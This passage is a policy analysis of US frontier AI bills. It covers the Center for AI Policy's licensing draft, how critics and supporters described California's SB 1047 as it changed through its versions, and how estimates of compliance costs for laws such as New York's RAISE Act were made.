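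The next clause supports Chilson better. It provided that a new rule was not "substantially the same" as a rejected one if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress cancelled a rule that applied above 10^25 FLOP, the agency could lower the threshold by 20%, to 8 × 10^24, and put the stricter rule into effect at once. To cancel that rule, Congress would have to pass a second resolution, which the president could veto. The existing law is vague about what counts as the same rule, but by early 2021 only two agencies had reissued a rule that Congress had cancelled. Mowshowitz called the 20% clause "shenanigans" and wanted it deleted.

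The draft also limited what judges could do. If the agency made a definition or scoring rule stricter, a court could not weaken or overturn the change without "clear and convincing evidence" either that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. That standard is demanding for both grounds, and the first would require a challenger to prove the absence of a major risk. A poorly reasoned rule within the agency's authority could therefore survive simply because nobody could prove that. Chilson wrote that SB 1047 made developers "prove a negative", a description that fits this clause in the federal draft well.

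It also supports his claim about a ratchet, since the draft gave no such protection to rules the agency had loosened. Another provision required the agency to review its high-concern thresholds every year and fix any that were not "adequate". Mowshowitz pointed out that the agency should also have had to check whether each threshold was still necessary. The agency would have had no matching duty to relax a rule if computers became ten times cheaper and a model that had once seemed dangerous turned out to be harmless.

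Defenders of the draft can answer that a rule that is too strict is a smaller mistake than one that is too lax, because an agency can loosen a rule the next year but cannot undo a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument for writing rules cautiously, but a weaker one for limiting the courts, because part of their purpose is to check whether officials have become too cautious.

Another clause stated that Congress intended to give the agency broad authority. The center presumably wrote it because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political importance. Chilson posted a passage online that included this clause, and described the passage as an attempt to get around checks from Congress and the courts. That was unfair to this clause, because the Court had asked for a clear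 statement from Congress.

Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, misdescribed a different clause. He wrote that it "almost literally" said AI was too scary to follow the Constitution, and that courts therefore could not strike down the law. The clause began by stating the act's purpose and warning that even a short gap in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. If a court found part of the act unconstitutional, the clause asked judges to keep the rest unless that would make it harder to reduce security risks, and to amend the faulty part as far as the Constitution permitted. This did not place the act above the Constitution, though the request to amend would probably have failed because American judges generally refuse to rewrite statutes.

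### The objections of a sympathetic reader

Mowshowitz called the draft serious and thoughtful and agreed with most of its main ideas, so his objections are more useful than those of someone who would have opposed any version.

His chief worry was the agency's discretion over permits. The scoring factors included the applicant's reputation, resources and willingness to carry out its plans, so a company could follow every written rule and still be refused because the judges did not trust it. He thought the government could end up denying Elon Musk a permit, or keeping out newcomers generally. A developer might also spend heavily on a model and try to score well on every factor without knowing in advance what would be enough. He wanted the draft to turn many of the scoring factors into fixed requirements.

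Chilson's complaint that the agency could "arbitrarily condition" permits is therefore one of his best supported. "Arbitrarily" is too strong, since the judges had to follow scoring rules and a developer could appeal. But when the rules require judges to assess whether an applicant is trustworthy, an appeal board will have difficulty saying that they were wrong.

Mowshowitz also explained why fixed requirements would not remove the problem. A company determined to evade a checklist will find a way to satisfy it without becoming safer. If the government is not allowed to consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, it must write stricter rules for every company, including careful ones. He was uncomfortable with the draft's answer but did not claim to have a better one.

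Mowshowitz had the opposite worry about appeals. A rejected developer could try again before the board and then in court, but he thought approving a dangerous model was a worse mistake than rejecting a safe one. He feared both favouritism, which is a reason to allow more appeals, and catastrophe, which is a reason to allow fewer.

Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance who had done political work outside AI to read the draft without hearing his opinion first. This person found it professionally written, "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake when an existing one could do the work. Another reader, Jules Robins, feared the law would do little unless its top officials believed in its purpose. He also saw a loophole for powerful models built for a supposedly narrow task. For example, a model might have to learn a great deal about the world to predict supply and demand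 well.

### What the 2025 revision changed

The center's revised draft, the Responsible AI Act of April 2025, covered fewer developers. It exempted those that spent less than $1 billion on training and those that made narrow AI with limited applications. Green-Lowe's 2024 claim that weather models were explicitly exempt fits this version much better than the earlier one.

Private auditors would also take over part of the work of checking safeguards, although a new Frontier AI Administration would still issue the deployment permits and could demand further safeguards first. Innocent parties could receive compensation for the government's actions in an emergency. The Center for AI Policy also kept security standards for data centres and "know-your-customer" rules, which require data centres to check who is using their computers.

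These changes answer some of the critics' objections. The $1 billion exemption would have protected hobbyists and university laboratories, and specialist auditors might judge safeguards better than a randomly chosen panel. However, the exemption had the usual weakness of a spending test, since it would also have exempted a dangerous model that was cheap to build. The government also still made the final decision on whether a developer could release a covered model, so the objection to licensing as a prior restraint applied to this version too.

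The center did not mention the 20% clause, the limits on judicial review or the long prison sentences in its announcement. Critics should check whether these provisions survived the revision before attributing them to the 2025 draft.

The center published the revision before it had finished estimating the law's cost. Kraus (2025) reported in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the center's Claudia Wilson had since completed "a careful mathematical estimate" of the total cost to government and business. Counting both was sensible, because companies need staff to write license applications and the government needs staff to read them. Kraus did not give the total or explain the method in the newsletter, so "careful" is only the center's opinion of its own work.

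### The end of the center

That newsletter was also the center's farewell. Green-Lowe had warned in an appeal for donations that traditional donors would not fund the center and that it would have to close within 30 days. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* (2025) confirmed that it had shut down for lack of money. The center had little time to promote the revised draft.

A former employee gave a fuller account in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025). In two years the center held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its edits to their bills. The former employee blames the closure partly on donors who prefer research to lobbying, and partly on the center for hiring too quickly and losing two founding members after disagreements about direction. The former employee was also asking readers to donate to similar groups, and so had a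 reason to emphasize the center's successes, but admits that nobody really knows how much it achieved.

The author also calls the model bill "a licensing regime", which supports Chilson's basic description of it. In 2025, the author knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comparable legislative framework. The closure is little evidence of what Congress thought of the draft, because Congress never considered it.

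Later federal bills have borrowed or reinvented parts of the idea, including the compulsory testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the yearly outside audits in the FRONTIER Act. The center's 2025 draft required a developer to pass an audit before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act's audit checks whether the developer is complying with the law, and the developer publishes a redacted report, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

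The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in 2026 that President Trump had taken control of the release of powerful new models, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. If that is right, developers now need something like a license, without the statutory deadline and right of appeal that the 2024 draft would have given them.

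## Whether critics misdescribed liability and criminal penalties in California's SB 1047

Unlike the Center for AI Policy's draft, which never reached a committee, SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature. Scott Wiener rewrote it several times before it passed, so a claim about the bill could be accurate in May and wrong by September. Some critics made claims that no version supports, including the best-known one, that engineers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. But Wiener also misdescribed his own bill, and in August he amended it on several points where he had told critics they were mistaken.

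### What the bill required, and when

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied mainly to developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training, a developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model.

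Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included a biological weapon that caused mass casualties and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The bill set no minimum number of casualties for most reports, unlike the three state laws enacted later.

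Orrick (2024), a law firm, dates the Senate's vote to May 21. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists later amendments on June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. The disputed provisions changed as follows:

| | Senate version (May 16) | June 5 | Late June and July | Final text (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP, or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Adds fine-tuning of a covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
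| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger, to earn an exemption | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance", with no exemption | "Reasonable care" |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a new board | The board and an existing state agency |
| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | Those held by "a person" | Those held by the developer or a cloud operator, with an exception | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only those the developer controls |
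| Civil penalty without harm or imminent risk | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |

Some changes made the bill stricter, although others weakened it. The June 5 text left outside audits largely to the developer's judgement, while the final text required an outside audit every year from 2026. Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that the ban on dangerous models did not mention private use. The final text extended the ban to a developer's own use of its model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

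### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

The startup investor Y Combinator wrote in a letter opposing the bill that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) quoted that sentence on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and called it a scare tactic.

Y Combinator's statement was false on the day Wiener answered it, although the bill did contain a criminal penalty at the time. Each year the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying, and had to describe the harms its model might cause. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, but an honest mistake is not perjury. An officer would commit a crime if she certified that a model could not help build a pathogen when she knew that it could,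 but not if careful tests had found nothing and a user later discovered a trick that the testers had missed.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a review of four disputed claims, quotes a more extreme claim, that the Frontier Model Division had "police powers" to jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. The division could review certifications and advise the attorney general, but it could not arrest or prosecute anyone.

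Andreessen Horowitz's public warning was more careful, and accurately referred to "civil and in some cases criminal liability". Wiener called this misleading, partly because it suggested that the bill covered startups, but he accepted that people who deliberately lied to the government could face criminal charges. The official summary attached to the June 5 text also described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury".

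In its August 2 reply, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz argued that officers would have to swear to matters as imprecise as the "magnitude" of possible harms, and might then be prosecuted for leaving out some dire consequence, however unlikely. This prediction about prosecutors is weak, because they would still have to prove what the officer knew. The firm also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. That prediction probably deserved more attention than it got, since it could come true even if nobody was ever charged.

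Wiener oversimplified perjury. Under section 125 of California's Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true is equivalent to a statement she knows to be false. An officer who certified without qualification that a model was safe, without seeing any test results, might have risked a perjury charge even if she hoped the statement was true. She could have protected herself by stating what she did not know, which was possible in a certificate that called for an assessment of risk.

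The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, states that the amended bill imposed no new criminal liability. Brookings doubts that the change made much practical difference, because perjury convictions are rare. Critics who oppose prison for an executive who lies about a catastrophic risk are making a value judgement, not misreading the bill.

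### Proving that a model can never cause harm

Neil Chilson wrote in Reason that developers of certain expensive models had to prove in advance that their product "could never be used" to cause critical damage. According to Brookings, a group of Caltech researchers called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible", and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said that developers would have to predict every possible use of a model.

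These critics had some basis for their claim in the Senate version, which offered a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's requirements to a developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Meeting that test is close to proving a negative. But the exemption was optional, and a developer that could not meet the test could still train its model if it followed the safety rules.

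Wiener softened the wording on June 5, a change that MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links to concerns from industry groups. Developers now had to provide "reasonable assurance", which the new text defined as neither "full certainty" nor "practical certainty". Chilson's article mentions an expense threshold, good faith and reasonable foreseeability, all of which appear in the June 5 text. If he had read that version, "never" was plainly wrong, and it exaggerated the Senate version too.

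The California Chamber of Commerce correctly objected that a developer could claim the bill's exemption before training only by judging the abilities of a model that did not yet exist. The chamber overstated the problem in saying that this prevented companies from training frontier models at all, since they could train without the exemption. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and removed the exemption in June.

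Andreessen Horowitz's August letter made a fairer objection than Chilson's, which was that the bill stated what "reasonable assurance" did not mean without defining it. Two weeks later Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. The new text also listed factors for judges to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

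Calvin explained the amendment by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every potential harm. Critics had made much the same point. Brookings thinks the critics' misleading claims about certainty probably helped bring about the amendment. It also thinks the amendment probably made the law more predictable but the safety work less rigorous.

### Blocking a research proposal

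Chilson also claimed that if the Frontier Model Division disliked an AI research proposal, it could impose conditions or "block it entirely". The California Legislature's June 5 text gave the division no such power. Under that text, a developer would send the division its safety protocol and certifications but would not have to wait for an answer. If the division suspected a violation, it could advise the attorney general, who could sue, and a judge would decide the case.

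He was also wrong that the governor would gain emergency powers. The division would have advised on when the governor's existing powers might apply to an AI emergency. His claim about cloud companies was closer to the bill, which did require them to be able to shut models down in an emergency.

The division still had more power than its defenders usually admitted. Under the June 5 text, a developer without an exemption had to follow all of the division's relevant guidance, and its protocol had to meet any further criteria the division set. Officials could therefore have written rules for all such developers, though they could not veto an individual company's project. The text also prohibited developers from beginning training while an unreasonable risk remained. Chilson's fear that the state might approve a plan and later punish the company also had some basis, because a court could decide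 that a developer had claimed its exemption unreasonably, for instance if another laboratory had already identified the danger.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote on June 18 that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". In the same document, it proposed that from 2028 no developer could use or release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from a private auditor. The committee's statement was literally true because the auditor would be private, but the Frontier Model Division would have accredited the auditors, and a certificate required before release is very close to a licence.

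The final text required a yearly audit but no certificate. It removed the division, gave its main remaining duties to an existing agency, and kept a board to oversee that agency's work on the bill. A critic who warned in September 2024 that the division would block research was describing an office the bill no longer included.

### Shutting down open-weight models

A developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Li argued that the shutdown requirement would therefore kill open-source AI, and Y Combinator warned that the requirement could become a de facto ban. Wiener replied on July 1 that it applied only to models under the developer's control. He believed the bill had never required developers to shut down modified copies outside their control, and said recent amendments had made this "crystal clear".

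Critics had not misdescribed the shutdown requirement. The Senate version defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy on computers in the possession of "a person", which the bill defined to include any individual or company. Taken literally, that included a stranger's laptop. Brookings writes that the versions before June 20 unambiguously required developer control, which is too generous to the drafters.

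The June 5 text narrowed the definition to copies held by the developer or a cloud operator. It also made an exception for models offered under a standard, non-negotiated licence, which is how companies usually publish open weights. The Chamber of Commerce rightly complained that this exception was hard to interpret.

From June 20, the bill's definition of a shutdown covered "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz argued that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so the first phrase reached every covered model, wherever it was. Wiener could point out that the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, which put a downloaded copy under the second phrase, and that the committee had explained that it meant to leave out copies beyond the developer's control. A court might well have agreed with him, but the definition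 was not crystal clear, since it took this much work to interpret.

On August 11, Wiener (2024) repeated in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill was clear on this point. He was answering Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticized the bill. Later that month the legislature settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase as well, conceding the firm's point about the drafting.

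The firm's other complaints about the shutdown rule were weaker. It warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, but the bill did not require one inside the model, and the committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware. The firm also said that developers could not know before training whether the bill would cover a model. But the thresholds were based on the amount of computing and its cost, and a company would presumably estimate both before spending $100 million.

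Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about liability for what other people did with their models. From late June, the bill made a developer responsible for guarding against critical harm from copies that others had modified, even with fine-tuning that used almost 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." OpenAI says fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

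Brookings adds that a determined person can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It accepts that a jury might therefore find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions. Wiener's assurance that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development was a shaky legal prediction. The prediction that it would effectively ban open releases was exaggerated, because the bill restricted only very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster and would have allowed open models that could not help anyone cause one.

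The drafters tried to reassure these developers in August by limiting liability to harm that a model had "materially enabled". They also added a $10 million minimum to the definition of a fine-tuned derivative, so a copy that somebody had altered for $2.50 apparently did not count as one. The attorney general could still have argued that the original model materially enabled harm done with that copy, and neither side could tell an open-weight developer with confidence how such a case would end.

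### Whether the bill covered startups

Wiener said repeatedly that the bill did not apply to startups, but it had no exemption for young or small companies. A two-year-old firm that spent $150 million on computing for one model would have had the same duties as Google. He could accurately have said that the bill would cover very few startups.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model, and startups also have to spend the money they raise on salaries, rent and running their products.

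The firm was right about fine-tuning. In July the bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and it set no minimum cost. Wiener mentioned this rule in one part of his letter but elsewhere said that only models costing over $100 million were covered. Brookings lists the firm's statement about fine-tuning costs among the misrepresentations, but the statement matched the bill's August 2 text. At the price implied by the bill's main threshold, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, so the rule would have affected few companies. A $10 million minimum, which no agency could change, was added later in August.

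Andreessen Horowitz made two claims that the bill's text does not support. It said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and making a small modification did not make someone a developer. It also said that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, by estimate, GPT-4. But it counted the computing power used for each model's entire original training, whereas the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, the bill's compute threshold for covered models. This also counts against Y Combinator's suggestion that the bill could apply to Google's search algorithm.

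The firm's prediction that the thresholds would soon catch many startups would have been much more plausible in May, because the Senate version also covered any model likely to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a similar clause in an earlier draft. Training methods improve, so within a few years a startup might have built a model that good for $5 million and found itself regulated. Wiener removed this clause on June 5 and added the $100 million minimum, and he says he did so partly to protect startups.

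After that, cheaper computing would have removed models from the bill's coverage, because a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $60 million would no longer qualify. Companies would have become covered only by spending more. Two years later, Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful of models above 10^26 operations, regardless of cost.

From 2027, regulators could have changed the computing thresholds. The firm said the bill set no limits on this power, but the June amendments required the division to follow scientific evidence and widely accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. Brookings reassured readers that the board could raise the thresholds if they became a problem, but did not mention that regulators could also lower them, which the startups feared. The $100 million minimum would have limited the effect either way.

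Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about whether the bill covered companies outside California. Wiener said it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so moving to Texas would not help a company avoid it. The firm answered that the bill contained no such provision, and the final text does define a developer without mentioning California. Courts generally presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so a judge might have had to decide whether this one applied more widely. The firm weakened its case by also arguing that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, because a judge would have found it difficult to accept both that the bill was too burdensome for other states and that it did not apply there. Whether companies would have left California is a separate question that depends on evidence about earlier laws.

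### New civil liability

Wiener listed as false the claim that SB 1047 created new liability for startups. He wrote that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, and that his bill was far narrower. It let only the attorney general sue, and "if and only if" a developer had neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs".

That was false on July 1. Under the June 5 text, the attorney general could sue anyone violating the act and seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations, without showing that anyone had been hurt. Calvin lists the requirement of actual harm or imminent risk among the August amendments. Brookings says Anthropic asked for that change, and that the state could previously have sued over negligent practices before any harm. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the first penalty could have reached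 $10 million, ten times the maximum in the law California eventually passed.

Even the final text allowed a penalty without a catastrophe, if a violation injured one person or damaged some property. Brookings overstates the August change in saying that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The harm condition applied to the civil penalty, and the state could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before any injury.

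Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that the bill created new civil liability, but its account of existing law was less convincing. The firm said that contracts between developers and users often prevent negligence claims, and cited a rule about purely financial losses. A hospital patient injured in a cyberattack would have no contract with the developer and would be claiming for physical injury. The final text also stopped developers from using contracts to shift liability under the act to their customers.

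The firm objected that the attorney general could seek an order to shut down or delete a model on which other businesses might depend. The August amendments removed explicit mention of both remedies, but a court could still grant any other relief it considered appropriate, so the risk was reduced but not eliminated. The firm also feared that competitors would obtain confidential safety reports through public-records requests, but the final text exempted the copies that developers gave to the attorney general.

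According to Brookings, the bill largely clarified a duty of care that developers already had. If so, it is hard to see why the bill was needed. A better defence is that it would have eased the problems of proof that Gabriel Weil sees in negligence suits. It would have required developers to keep a written protocol and test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. A prosecutor, and perhaps a private victim suing under ordinary law, could have used these documents in court. Supporters were reluctant to make this argument in 2024 because it meant admitting that developers would be easier to sue.

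### The veto

The legislature gave the bill final approval on August 29, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. Some of the objections in his veto message overlapped with the critics' other arguments, but he did not repeat the claims about jail, proof of perfect safety, blocked research or an open-source ban.

Newsom's objection that the bill ignored how people would use a model was the closest to the critics' case. Andreessen Horowitz had urged Wiener to penalize bad conduct and leave development alone. Newsom did not go as far as the firm, because he agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe. His complaint that the bill was not based on evidence also resembles the firm's description of the bill's burdens as "unproven and arbitrary".

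Newsom shared the critics' premise that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but he objected that the bill left out small models. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz feared that the bill would reach small companies. A law that met Newsom's objection would have regulated more startups than SB 1047 did.

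## What compliance costs, and how the estimates were made

Critics of frontier AI bills often call them expensive, but most of the cost figures they can cite are forecasts, and the largest are for laws on other subjects, such as consumer privacy. Will Rinehart, who criticized New York's RAISE Act for AEI, published three sets of estimates in 2025, which he made partly by asking chatbots how long compliance would take. Most of the other figures come from government agencies.

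| Rule | Estimate | Method | Businesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, a draft from spring 2025 | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | Chatbots read the bill | About five |
| Commerce Department reporting rule, proposed in 2024 | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together | Agency estimate, with no breakdown | 0–15 |
| California privacy rules: risk assessments | 120 hours in the first year, then 18–36 a year | Economists talked to people in the industry | 13,082–52,326 |
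| California privacy rules: automated decisions | 240–360 hours in the first year, then 36–108 a year | Economists extrapolated from their other estimates | 13,082–52,326 |
| California AB 1018, on automated decisions | $620,000–$8.3 million per business over ten years | Four chatbots | Businesses in most industries |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | About $2 million a year for the state's Department of Justice | The department's own forecast | Developers' costs not estimated |

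### The estimate for the RAISE Act

Rinehart asked several leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier model company would need to comply. His AEI article reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He described the first year's work as effectively one full-time job. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year estimates range from about half of a full-time job to one and a third.

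The article does not convert the hours into dollars, but two hourly rates from his other work allow a rough estimate. At $100.61, a lawyer's wage in a California government study, the 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. At $395, a market rate for front-end engineers, they cost about $1.1 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier state duties, those costs are 0.06% and 0.22% of revenue.

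Neither rate fits a frontier laboratory well. An engineer whose pay and benefits total $1 million a year costs about $480 an hour. If such engineers did all the work, compliance would cost $1.35 million, or 0.27% of revenue. Revenue is also the wrong comparison for the draft that Rinehart used, because that draft covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing, regardless of their revenue. The $283,000 and $1.1 million estimates are 0.3% and 1.1% of $100 million.

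At any of these rates, staff time is a minor expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Critics who think the law is a heavy burden need to show that the burden comes from something else.

*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an anonymous page generated with Anthropic's Claude, breaks down the hours that compliance might take. It estimates 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 afterwards. These totals nearly match the top of Rinehart's ranges, so the page may be one of his runs, but nothing on it confirms this. The estimate includes 400 to 600 hours for writing the safety protocol, 400 to 500 for legal work such as reviewing contracts, and 100 to 150 for preparing to report incidents.

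Claude added these items up wrongly. They come to 1,900 to 2,600 hours in the first year and 800 to 1,115 in later years. If Rinehart did use this answer, the top of his range for later years should be 1,115 hours or the next-highest chatbot estimate, whichever is higher, not 1,600.

### Costs that the hours leave out

The Claude page includes 300 to 400 hours of company staff time for a yearly audit, to choose an auditor, prepare documents and redact the report. It doesn't include the auditor's fee. In a hypothetical case, five auditors working for three months at $395 an hour would charge about $1 million, nearly doubling the $1.1 million staff cost. Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028.

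The hour estimates also leave out each large developer's share of the New York regulator's costs. The California Assembly's appropriations committee reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need $2 million a year, including funding for eight staff, to carry out the July 2025 version of SB 53. If New York's office cost the same and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $400,000, more than the $283,000 for staff time at a lawyer's wage.

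Delay could cost more than either. If a developer with $500 million in revenue expects a new model to increase its sales by 10%, each week of delay postpones or loses about $1 million in sales, roughly the whole first year's staff cost at $395 an hour. A disclosure law could hold up a launch only if a report was late. For that developer, a single 60-day permit decision under the Center for AI Policy's licensing draft would have put about $8 million of sales at risk. The estimate for RAISE therefore can't be used to predict what a licensing law would cost.

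Legal risk has fallen since Rinehart wrote, because New York cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with a 5% chance of paying the maximum in a given year, the expected penalty dropped from $500,000 to $50,000, before lawyers' fees.

The largest omission is probably the cost of changing a model. If the draft's ban on unreasonably risky releases had led a company to retrain or abandon a model, it might have lost tens of millions of dollars in computing alone, and an estimate based on compliance hours would not have included that loss. The final law has no such ban, so the engineering cost depends largely on what developers have promised in their own safety frameworks.

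Rinehart's method can also overstate costs, because a chatbot reading a bill counts every task in it, including those a company already does. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks, so for them the law's only cost is that of the tasks it adds. Similarly, when a second law resembles the first, only its new requirements add costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks New York's alignment with California has spared developers most of the extra work that supporters of a federal override had predicted. A company with no framework would have to do all the work, but New York would not require one until the company's revenue passed $500 million.

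Mowshowitz thought the version of RAISE with $10 million fines was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs. The staff-time figures are consistent with that, but he was also judging the bill's text without using any company's accounts.

### The draft that the chatbots read

The penalties in Rinehart's article, 5% and 15% of computing costs, come from the original bill text of March 27, 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The Claude page lists penalties of $10 million and $30 million and says companies would send their protocols to the state's homeland security division. Both details match the amended New York State Senate print, 6953-A, which FastDemocracy's *S 6953* (2025) dates to June 3. If the Claude page was one of Rinehart's runs, his article describes the penalties from one version of the bill but estimates the compliance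 costs of another.

The hours differ little between those two drafts, because both required a yearly outside audit, whistleblower protections and a safety protocol before a new developer began training. The next print from the New York State Senate, 6953-B, dropped all three. Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) dates that print to June 9, two days before Rinehart's article, and both houses passed it on June 12. In the Claude page's breakdown, the dropped duties account for 650 to 850 of the first year's hours, about a third of the total.

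Rinehart did not estimate the cost of the bill that the legislature passed, and New York has since rewritten that bill. His figures may be too high for the final law, which dropped the audit, or too low, because it added registration and regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. They are still useful as a rough guide to scale, because a few hundred hours more or less would not raise the workload from one or two jobs to a whole department.

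### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The closest official estimate for a frontier AI rule comes from the Commerce Department. In September 2024 it proposed that companies report every three months on any training run above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. A company would first email a notice, then have 30 days to answer questions on topics such as its security measures and safety test results (Federal Register, 2024).

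The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents", and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It gave no figure per company. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours each. But 15 was the department's upper limit, so 333 is the minimum average. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

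This affects Rinehart's main comparison, in which he asked three chatbots to estimate the hours needed to comply with the same rule. Claude's answer was 1,140 hours, which he described as more than three times the official estimate of 333. ChatGPT's answer of 280 hours and Grok's of 380 were already close to the official one. If the rule had covered five companies, the department's estimate would have been close to Claude's. Five is a plausible number, since MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers that RAISE would cover. The Commerce rule would probably have covered a few more, because it also applied to companies that owned large clusters.

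Rinehart notes that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the CCIA told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Their members know more about their costs than the department does, but they also benefit if officials think reporting is expensive. He also cites Peko Wan's estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Wan is the chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so it is not clear why she would know what reporting on a frontier model costs.

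Nobody can check these forecasts against experience with the rule, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. But in January 2024 the department had sent AI developers a compulsory survey on much the same subjects. The hours developers spent answering that survey would be better evidence than any of the forecasts.

### California's privacy rules and the totals in billions

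The biggest numbers in Rinehart's March 2025 article come from California's consumer privacy rules. Economists working for the state estimated the cost of requiring businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. After talking to people in the industry, they estimated that the work would take each business 120 hours in the first year. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40, or $6,768 per business for the 120 hours.

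California's privacy law applied to 52,326 businesses, but the economists did not know how many would have to do these assessments, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100%. This gave first-year totals of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and the economists used the average, $207 million. For later years they assumed 15% to 30% of the first year's cost. Complying with a second rule, on automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, would take programmers 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or up to $32,810 per business.

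Rinehart objected to averaging the three scenarios and preferred the one that includes all 52,326 businesses, arguing that all of them would eventually have to comply. That does not follow from his own description of the rule, which applies when a business does something risky with personal information, such as selling it. It is reasonable to use that scenario as an upper limit, but not as the best estimate.

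Rinehart also tried higher wages, because a small business may have to hire a consultant. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, the risk assessment costs $17,760. He used $395 an hour for the programming. The adjustment is reasonable for a dentist's office, but a frontier developer already employs lawyers and security engineers. Rinehart preferred the official wages and treated the market rates as an extreme case.

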